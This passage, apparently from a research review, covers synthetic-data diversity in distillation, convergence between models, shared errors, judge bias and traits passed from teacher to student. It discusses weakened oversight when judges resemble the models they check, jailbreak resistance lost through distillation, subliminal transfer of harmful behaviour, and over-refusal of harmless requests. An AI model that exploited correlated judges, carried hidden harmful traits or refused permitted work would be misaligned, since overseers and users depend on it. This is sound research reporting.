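The most direct remedy is to give the teacher more varied starting points. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) used a model to write new problems from different numbers of GSM8K seed problems, from one to the full training set. The measured diversity of each dataset correlated with the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter student trained on it.

More sources don't always help, though. When building their dataset of 100,000 agent trajectories, Raoof and colleagues tried taking tasks from the best 4, 8 or 16 sources. The resulting students solved 45.3, 49.0 and 40.3 percent of a SWE-Bench subset, and 21.7, 22.9 and 20.6 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Going from 4 to 8 sources brought no reliable gain across the benchmarks, and going to 16 lowered every score, perhaps because the extra sources were weaker. In smaller experiments, students trained on tasks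 selected for varied embeddings averaged 14.8 percent, barely above the 14.1 percent for random selection.

Another popular method is to have the teacher write as a particular person. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested how much variety this adds. One measure was the compression ratio, which is higher for repetitive text because a computer can store it in less space. Two sets of human-written prompts had ratios of 2.47 and 2.58, while two sets written with personas had 2.84 and 3.20. The synthetic prompts were also less varied on most of the other measures.

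Personas made answers slightly more varied when the model was large. Across 100 creative-writing prompts, detailed personas lowered DeepSeek-V3's compression ratio from 2.36 to 2.27 (lower means more varied). Personas cut to their first phrase, such as "a PR manager", lowered it to 2.30, so the detail contributed little. Asking for answers about as long as a human's, without a persona, lowered it to 2.29.

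### Base-model drafts

If post-training makes teachers repetitive, a developer can draft data with a base model, which has had no post-training. *BARE* prompts a base model with three examples to draft each item, then has an instruction-tuned model correct and improve the draft while keeping its basic idea. In one case, the base model wrote an ambiguous problem and answered it wrongly. The tuned model clarified the question and fixed the reasoning.

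Zhu, Asawa and colleagues used several methods to write 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each set and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K:

| Who wrote the training problems | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Base model, then tuned Llama | 29.8% |
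| Base model, then GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The base model's problems were better for training than the tuned Llama's, even though they contained more mistakes. Combining base and tuned models worked better than using either kind alone, and GPT-4o was much more useful for improving drafts than for writing problems from scratch.

Base models can produce less varied output than tuned models. On a set of programming questions, the base model's output was more repetitive because it kept copying phrases from the examples in its prompt.

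### Several teachers

Schaffelder and Gatt also tested whether using several teachers reduces the loss of variety. They divided the Dolly questions among four models of similar size and compared the resulting dataset with one written entirely by a Llama model. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the perplexity of its answers was 1.38 after training on four teachers and 1.26 after training on one. For a 70-billion-parameter student with the largest teachers, it was 1.42 and 1.17. Training on human data still gave much higher values, 2.68 for the smaller student and 2.41 for the larger.

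Students trained on data from several teachers also predicted human-written answers better than students trained on data from one, and better than the original Llama models did. This suggests that the extra variety was not just noise. But the single teacher always belonged to the same family as the student, so some of the benefit may have come from using a teacher from a different family rather than from using several. A fairer test would compare the four teachers with one teacher from another family.

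### Asking for a range of answers

A cheaper option is to ask the teacher for many items in one reply, so that it can see what it has already written. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues compared this with other prompting methods, using GPT-4o to write mathematics problems. Lower similarity means more variety:

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different examples in each prompt | 0.463 |
| One problem at a time | 0.427 |
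| Instruction to differ from earlier problems | 0.398 |
| Several problems in one reply | 0.347 |
| Personas | 0.308 |
| Llama base model, for comparison | 0.313 |

Prompting with personas produced the least similar items, but mostly by changing the background details of the stories and not the mathematics. Asking for several items at once reduced the similarity of emails from 0.574 to 0.363. However, the researchers report that none of the prompting methods meaningfully improved the accuracy of a model trained on the emails.

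Verbalized Sampling extends the idea by asking for several answers with the probability of each, then drawing from that list. Asking for the probabilities may not be worthwhile. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, asking for probabilities raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8 to 87.2 percent.

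### Changing the filter or the loss

Developers can also keep unusual answers after the teacher has written them. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called DivPO, which selects answers that are both good and rare instead of just those with the highest scores.

Klypa and Cherednichenko changed the training loss instead. They argue that ordinary SFT reduces variety because the student neglects rare patterns in the new data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Their loss gives more weight to tokens the student does not yet predict well, and it stops the student from becoming too confident in any one token. After SFT on Alpaca with this loss, Llama 3.1 8B had a Self-BLEU of 20.9 on the short instructions, compared with 44.5 after ordinary SFT. Its average quality grade fell only from 4.2 to 4.0.

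The drawback was larger in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the new loss solved 88.0 percent of GSM8K problems at least once in several attempts, up from 81.7 percent with ordinary SFT, but only 46.8 percent of its individual attempts were correct, down from 60.1 percent. That may be acceptable for a model about to undergo reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to learn from, but a user who asks each question only once is worse off.

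## Whether shared teachers make different models alike

If many developers sample from the same few teachers, their models may become more alike as well as less varied individually. There is fairly good evidence that different models give similar answers, but much weaker evidence that distillation from common teachers is part of the reason.

### How similar different models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) conducted the best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 leading models 100 requests from records of real chatbot conversations, each with many acceptable answers, and sampled 50 responses per request from each model. They then compared the embeddings of the responses on a scale where identical texts score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

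The average similarity between two models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81 and sometimes used the same phrases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 responses to each request, picked out the 50 most similar and counted the models that had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answer.

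Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that this count needs a second reference point. If the models' answers were completely interchangeable, the 50 would be like a random draw from the pool, and the expected number of models would be:

$$25\left[1-\binom{1200}{50}\Big/\binom{1250}{50}\right] \approx 21.9$$

A count of eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody has measured the count for 25 writers who think differently.

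The similarity scores have a related problem, because any two sensible answers to the same request resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Schaeffer and colleagues treat 0.8 as the original study's threshold for convergence. The share of pairs above it was 20 percent when a language model judged which ideas differed and 32 percent when a clustering algorithm did.

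Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In the original study, 61.2 percent of pairs written by the same model exceeded 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This is evidence of repetition within models. The averages for pairs from different models start at 0.71, about the level of answers with different ideas.

The time metaphor is also a weaker example than it first appeared. Jiang and colleagues described the responses as forming two main clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 responses from the original project, 90.2 percent mentioned a river and 3.3 percent mentioned weaving. The rest made various rare comparisons. Responses about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a proper test needs human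 answers to the same request.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity of answers from people and models. The study used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three answers from different volunteers, and sampled 50 responses per request from each of 23 open-weight models. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two people, 0.750 between responses from two models and 0.857 between two responses from the same model. Using a different model therefore adds some variety, but less than asking a different person.

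Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque, which was one of the languages they handled worst. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the human average. The other eight all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text outside English.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the models' responses were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length by shortening the responses, but only when measuring repetition within a model. They also used only one embedding model to compare different models. Still, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett reached a similar conclusion on standard creativity tests, where the models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after adjusting for the structure of the responses.

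### Similar ideas in recognisable styles

Models can share ideas and still have distinct styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a response. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When they removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, leaving only word choice to go on, accuracy was still 88.9 percent. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on".

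Accuracy in telling the chatbots apart was still 91.4 percent after another model paraphrased their responses, but it fell to 58.1 percent when that model summarised each response in a paragraph. Much of what distinguishes the chatbots is therefore in their wording and level of detail. A shared teacher could make two students alike in style without making them alike in ideas or mistakes, so testing for one kind of similarity doesn't show whether the others are present.

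### Other reasons for models to be alike

Most language models use similar architectures, learn to predict the next token and train on overlapping collections of web pages. Their developers then use similar methods of preference training. Newer web pages also contain AI-written text, so a model can pick up ChatGPT's habits even if its developer never samples from ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possible causes of similarity between models, but do not test either.

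These explanations make different predictions:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Overlapping human-written text | Base models trained only on text from before ChatGPT already give similar answers |
| Similar preference training | Models become much more alike during that stage |
| AI-written text on the web | Base models trained on recent web pages are more alike than those trained on older ones |
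| Shared teachers | Students of one teacher are more alike than students of different teachers, given the same starting models and prompts |

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that base models already show some of the convergence. They had three base models complete metaphors after an opening in the style of a helpful chatbot. Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 percent and Qwen3 did so in 76 percent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Their metaphors varied more without the chatbot opening.

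This shows that models can converge without post-training, but human-written text may not be the cause, because the base models' pretraining data may have included AI-written text. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to give uniform answers, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more examples resembling instructions and answers.

In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, answers from the same model were already very similar after SFT, and the later stages of post-training increased the similarity only modestly. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of repetition in these models. Shared teachers remain a possible cause, because much of the SFT data for both families came from other models.

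Fortier and colleagues argue that SFT reveals and amplifies a base model's preferences but does not introduce new ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including one planted metaphor for each of five topics. Planted metaphors that were already the model's favourites appeared in 48 to 92 percent of later answers. The model did not learn strange metaphors about food, such as time as a sandwich.

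But five to seven copies of the strange time metaphor were enough for the model to learn it. A distillation dataset with hundreds of thousands of answers could easily repeat a teacher's favourite ideas that often. The experiment shows that a single example has little influence, but it doesn't rule out a teacher giving a student new habits.

### Students with the same teacher and with different teachers

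The most direct test of shared teachers is a pair of small experiments by Sun, Yin and colleagues. In one, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT-written conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent. In the other, they fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma:

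| Starting models | Teachers | Accuracy at telling the students apart (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 59.8% |
| Same | Different | 98.9% |

In these experiments, the students' style depended much more on the teacher than on the base model. Distillation from a common teacher can therefore make different models hard to tell apart.

This effect may not be specific to model-written data. Two models fine-tuned on the same human-written conversations might also become hard to distinguish, but Sun, Yin and colleagues did not include that comparison. They also tested only whether a classifier could recognise each student, not whether the students produced the same ideas or made the same mistakes. Each student was fine-tuned on data from a single source, while commercial models usually have many.

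*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) describes 20 students of one teacher that gave very similar answers. All 20 had the same training data and initial parameters, so the result shows that distillation is repeatable, but not that it makes different models converge.

A better test would be to train several base models on answers from several teachers, using the same prompts. Yang and colleagues trained 55 students this way, from 11 teachers and five base models, but they compared the students' scores, not their answers. Comparing the answers would show how much of the similarity comes from the teacher and how much from the base model. Adding students trained on human solutions would show whether model-written data has a distinct effect. Including base models trained only on older text would help separate the effects of deliberate distillation from those of AI-written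 web pages.

Nobody can say how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from shared teachers until someone runs such a test. Existing experiments show only that shared teachers and other causes can each make models alike.

### Inferring a model's teacher from its answers

Companies rarely disclose which teacher models they use, so some researchers have tried to infer them from a model's output. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24.

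Lee and colleagues interpret a high score as a high degree of distillation. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, and its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. This confirms that distillation can raise the score, but not that a high score implies distillation, because similar web data or preference training could also raise it.

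Their other test tricks models into giving a false identity, on the theory that a student may name itself after its teacher. This test can also mislead. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed all identifying names from its answers. After training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity, although no GPT model had taught it.

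Sun, Yin and colleagues left one model out when training their classifier, then checked which of the other models it attributed the excluded model's responses to. It attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, along with most of Claude's and Gemini's, although Lee and colleagues had rated Claude and Gemini among the least distilled models. The classifier had to choose one of the other models, even if none was a close match.

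Similarity also doesn't show which model learned from which. The classifier attributed 55.9 percent of ChatGPT's responses to Phi-4, a newer Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data. ChatGPT cannot have learned from a model that did not yet exist, so any influence must have gone from ChatGPT to Phi-4 or come from a common source.

Wrong answers can also reveal relationships between models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) uses shared errors on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, to arrange 37 models in a tree. The tree resembles a family tree, but two models may share a branch because of a common teacher, a common base model or similar ability.

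*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among the model pairs it studied, Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time when both were wrong. Coincidence can't explain this, but the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. The answers alone can't show whether the models share a base model, training data or something else.

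### Shared errors

Similarity matters for oversight because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of questions wrong and a second model with the same error rate checks it. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 percent of questions. If the checker is wrong on half the questions the first model gets wrong, the share that both get wrong rises to 5 percent. When both are wrong, comparing their answers can still reveal the problem unless they give the same wrong answer.

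Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. In the researchers' statistical model for Helm, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time if both had average accuracy, and about 74 percent of the time if both were one standard deviation above average.

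Shared teachers could explain part of this, but the researchers did not compare the models' training data. Another possibility is that strong models fail mainly on questions with an especially plausible wrong option. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two good models would agree on the right answer and the benchmark would mark both wrong.

Shared errors also limit how much a developer gains by polling several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

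Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of that agreement may be justified, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but it also means that an applicant whom one model misjudges may have little chance with another.

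### Judges that favour similar models

A judge that shares a model's misconceptions will tend to accept its mistakes. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

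$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models choose the same option if each one picks according to its own probabilities. For questions with $m$ options, the expected agreement is:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}$$

$\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option. If both are 0.8 and there are four options, the expected agreement is about 0.65, so an observed agreement of 0.75 gives a CAPA of 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely.

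Goel and colleagues had nine judges assess 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate accuracy and similarity. The judges marked the written answers as right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41.

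Excluding a judge's own answers is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity itself raised the marks. One plausible mechanism is that a judge marks another model's wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

Goel and colleagues found that popular models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, it will be harder to find one model that catches another's mistakes. A teacher may also be less useful when it is similar to its student. In their experiments with 12 pairs of models, a strong student gained more from a weaker model's labels on tasks where the two differed more.

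### When the judge also taught the student

Distillation creates a more specific problem when the teacher, or a closely related model, later judges the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained a separate copy of a base model on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students in pairs. Both students in a pair had the same base model and prompts, so the only intended difference was the teacher's answers.

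Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge than it does on average with the two teachers:

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right]$$

Here $\bar{W}_i$ is the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$, and $\bar{W}_j$ is the same for the other student. If each student wins 60 percent of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40 percent with the other teacher, the score is 20 percent. Averaged over two benchmarks, the results were:

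| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The large scores all involve Gemini. The score for GPT-4o and Llama is near zero, possibly because the two models judge outputs similarly. The measure depends on differences between the judges' verdicts, so it can't detect a bias they share.

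Leakage also occurred when the judge and the teacher were different models. Li, Sun and colleagues kept the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini but replaced the judges with other models from the teachers' families. The leakage score was 8.9 percent with closely related versions and 2.8 percent with older ones. When they trained an intermediate student on the data and used it to teach a new student, the score was still about 20 percent.

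The type of training also mattered. SFT on the teachers' answers gave the score of 23.6 percent, while preference training on the teachers' choices between two answers gave 5.2 percent. Mixing in data from people or other models reduced the leakage, but with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

Style seems to be part of the cause. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent after another model rewrote their answers to remove the distinctive style. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8 percent. The judges were no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, so they did not need to identify a student to favour it. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems.

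The effect on one public leaderboard looks small. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge, ranked the three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT's answers, an average of 1.33 places higher than a leaderboard based on human votes did. Three models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the two leaderboards use different questions.

Using a judge from a different family should help, but such judges also give their own students high scores, so no judge is neutral by default. Li, Sun and colleagues also tried to correct the bias with a separate set of human-labelled examples. Without correction, GPT-4's rate of errors in favour of its students was 17.8 points higher than its rate of errors against them. Adjusting its scores with the human labels reduced the gap to 7.3 points, while paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it.

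## Errors, habits and hidden traits passed from teacher to student

A student model can learn its teacher's style along with the task, which may be part of the reason when a teacher acting as judge scores its own student higher. The student can also inherit wrong facts, overconfidence, attitudes to risk and even preferences that never appear in the training text. Filters can remove errors that a reader would spot, but they are much less effective against the other traits.

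### Errors in the teacher's text

SFT makes the student more likely to reproduce everything the teacher wrote, including its errors. A verifier that checks only final answers doesn't remove faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Most factual errors in answers that no program can check also stay in the training data.

*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared students trained on a teacher's translations with models of the same size trained on the original human data. The students memorised more of the human data, though they had never seen it, by 3.4 percent on a test of exact matches and 57 percent on a stricter test, in which a model has to reproduce the full translation from only part of the source text. They also hallucinated more often, but they smoothed out more of the noise in low-quality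 parts of the data.

The training loss affects which errors pass from teacher to student. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted an error in a teacher by fine-tuning it on lists, 2.2 percent of which stopped after the seventh item. The teacher made this mistake in 2.25 percent of test samples. After on-policy distillation, students made it in about 1.5 percent of samples with forward KL and in none of 6,400 samples with reverse KL.

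Reverse KL gives little weight to tokens that the student almost never writes. This is bad for variety, but it also protected students from a teacher's rare errors, at least over the 84 training steps in this experiment.

### Students that use the teacher's name

Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* attributes this to supervised fine-tuning on Claude's output. A model trained to predict the next token learns which tokens tend to occur together and regularly reproduces those clusters. If the training data often contains phrases such as "I'm Claude", the student learns to produce them in similar contexts, which doesn't require any representation of what Claude is.

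Lambert thinks the phrases come from reasoning traces that developers extracted from Claude against Anthropic's wishes. He reasons that Claude's visible answers would probably not contain the phrases. His account is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it, and a model could learn the same phrases from AI-written web pages.

Deleting the name from the data may not stop a student from picking up the identity. In the experiment with a Qwen teacher posing as GPT, the student ranked GPT as its most likely identity even though researchers had removed all identifying names. The cluster a student learns can evidently include other features of the text associated with a name.

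### Confident answers without the knowledge behind them

Training on correct answers can also do harm if the student hasn't learned the facts behind them. Suppose a teacher gives the opening years of 1,000 bridges, and the student can already produce 600 of them correctly. For the other 400, the student can reduce its loss by memorising each year, which is slow, or by becoming more likely to state a year it hasn't learned. The second change could also make it more likely to state unlearned answers to other questions.

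*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) makes this argument and adds that the reverse mismatch can occur. If the training answer is "I don't know" but the student does know, the student learns to withhold information.

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), in which researchers varied the share of fine-tuning questions whose answers were new to the model. The model learned new facts much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites similar results for long answers and for individual claims in instruction data.

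These results show that new facts cause hallucinations, but they don't show that the model has learned to guess. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tests another explanation, that new facts interfere with similar facts the model learned earlier. Models learned that an invented city, "Bergadena", is in Greece, and then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new place had a meaningless label, "Loc_fcfb42", the mistakes didn't appear, even with many new facts. If the models had learned a general habit of guessing, they should have made mistakes in both cases.

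The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the student learns to guess, the developer should remove facts the student doesn't know or replace the teacher's answers with the student's own. If the problem is interference, the developer can keep the new facts and add a penalty that holds the student's other predictions near their original values. In the interference experiments, the model trained with this penalty learned the new facts and kept its old ones.

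*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. Models trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to hallucinate less, while those trained only on a teacher's traces hallucinated more. The paper suggests that the distilled models copied the form of reasoning without learning to use it to search their memory.

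However, models trained with reinforcement learning alone also hallucinated more, so imitation can't be the only cause. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that such comparisons don't isolate any one factor, because the models differ in data, rewards and training methods.

The teacher's training may contribute to overconfidence. RLVR typically gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same reward of zero, so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that students inherit the resulting overconfidence, and that it does the most damage on factual questions, where longer reasoning can't supply missing knowledge.

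### Refusals after training on reasoning traces

DeepSeek-R1's training included a round of reinforcement learning for safety, which used 106,000 prompts labelled as safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documented no such training for the students it distilled from R1. Their refusals therefore depend on whatever they learned from R1's answers and on how much of their earlier safety training they retained.

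The results vary widely between students. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares models before and after R1 distillation. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, one type of attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 7.9 percent of the time before distillation and 58.6 percent after. But Qwen3-8B and the base version of Qwen2.5-32B became more resistant to that type of attack, and two other Qwen models showed little improvement.

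The results for Llama and Qwen2.5-32B fit the expectation that a base model would gain from R1's caution and an instruction-tuned model would lose some of its own. Qwen3-8B is an exception, since it improved even though it had already been through post-training.

A model can also refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tests six models before and after distillation from R1. Refusals of risky questions declined significantly after distillation, especially on discrimination. But in one set of results, the rate of harmful answers fell for most models, and the highest rate fell from 17.8 to 7.6 percent.

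Adding safety examples after distillation makes a model safer, but can also make it refuse more harmless requests or reason less well. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two safety-tuned versions of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both were safer than the original, but they refused 36.4 and 41.2 percent of a set of harmless requests, compared with 1.6 percent for the original. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3 percent safety gain when the same distilled model trained on safety data from Qwen3-8B, but reasoning got worse in every test where one model trained on another's safety data.

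Copying a teacher's refusals can even make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), all three students trained on a teacher's responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) became easier to jailbreak. Keeping only simple refusals in the training data apparently prevented much of this loss of safety. Compared with the original models, the success rate of jailbreaks fell by 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.7 for Llama 3 8B, but still rose by 7 points for Gemma 2 2B. With either dataset, the students also scored lower on grade-school mathematics, a test of reasoning.

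### Attitudes to risk in correct answers

In those experiments, someone reading the data could see whether it contained refusals. Tang and Yen removed that clue in *Imprinting* (2026). They trained versions of Qwen3-32B to be more or less willing to accept harm to people, then had them answer ordinary science and knowledge questions. They kept only the questions every version could answer correctly and trained students with different base models on the correct answers.

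They tested the students on ManagerBench, where an AI agent must choose between meeting an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option in 56.3 percent of harm scenarios and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9 percent, a gap of 31 points. The gap between their students was almost as large:

| Student | Tokens left out of training | Harm avoidance, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
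|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Divergence tokens are the places where the two teachers would have chosen different next words after the same text. They made up only about 2 percent of the answers and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap much more than leaving out the same number of random tokens, so they carry a disproportionate share of the signal, but a substantial gap remained.

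Other remedies also fell short. The students of the two teachers still differed even after a different model paraphrased the answers. Preference training for safety raised the Qwen student's harm avoidance from 31.0 to 39.3 percent, but a student of the unmodified teacher reached 52.1 percent after the same training. SFT on safety examples cut harm avoidance to below 8 percent in all four students that Tang and Yen tried it on.

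The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and one of their three students hardly changed. The teacher's attitude also didn't consistently affect whether students complied with openly harmful requests. Tang and Yen chose extreme teachers to make the effect visible, so the differences between ordinary commercial teachers may be much smaller.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher could pass on a preference through data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. In the main experiment, the developer tells a teacher that it loves owls and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher receives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A filter discards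 any reply containing anything but correctly formatted numbers.

Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to favour owls and had it generate numbers. They then trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on those numbers without the owl instruction. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The researchers also found that a teacher trained to behave harmfully could pass on that behaviour through numbers, code or reasoning traces. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

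### Why a shared starting point matters

A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Suppose its preference for owls is $a$, and its output on number tasks is $a + b$. Both parameters start at 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls more strongly raises $a$ to 1.2, which raises its number output from 2 to 2.2. A student with the same starting values is then trained to output 2.2. Gradient descent raises both of its parameters equally, to 1.1, so its preference for owls also increases.

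Suppose the student instead starts with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, so its number output is 3. Training on the same data lowers both parameters to bring the output down to 2.2, and the student's liking for owls falls to 1.6 rather than rising.

The general argument works similarly. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $g$ the gradient of the loss that gives the teacher its trait. The teacher takes a small step, $-\varepsilon g$. The student then takes a step of size $\alpha$ to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. If $J$ records how those outputs change with each parameter, and the student minimises half the squared error, its step is:

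$$\Delta\theta_S = -\alpha\varepsilon\, J^{\top}J\,g$$

To a first approximation, this changes the teacher's original loss by:

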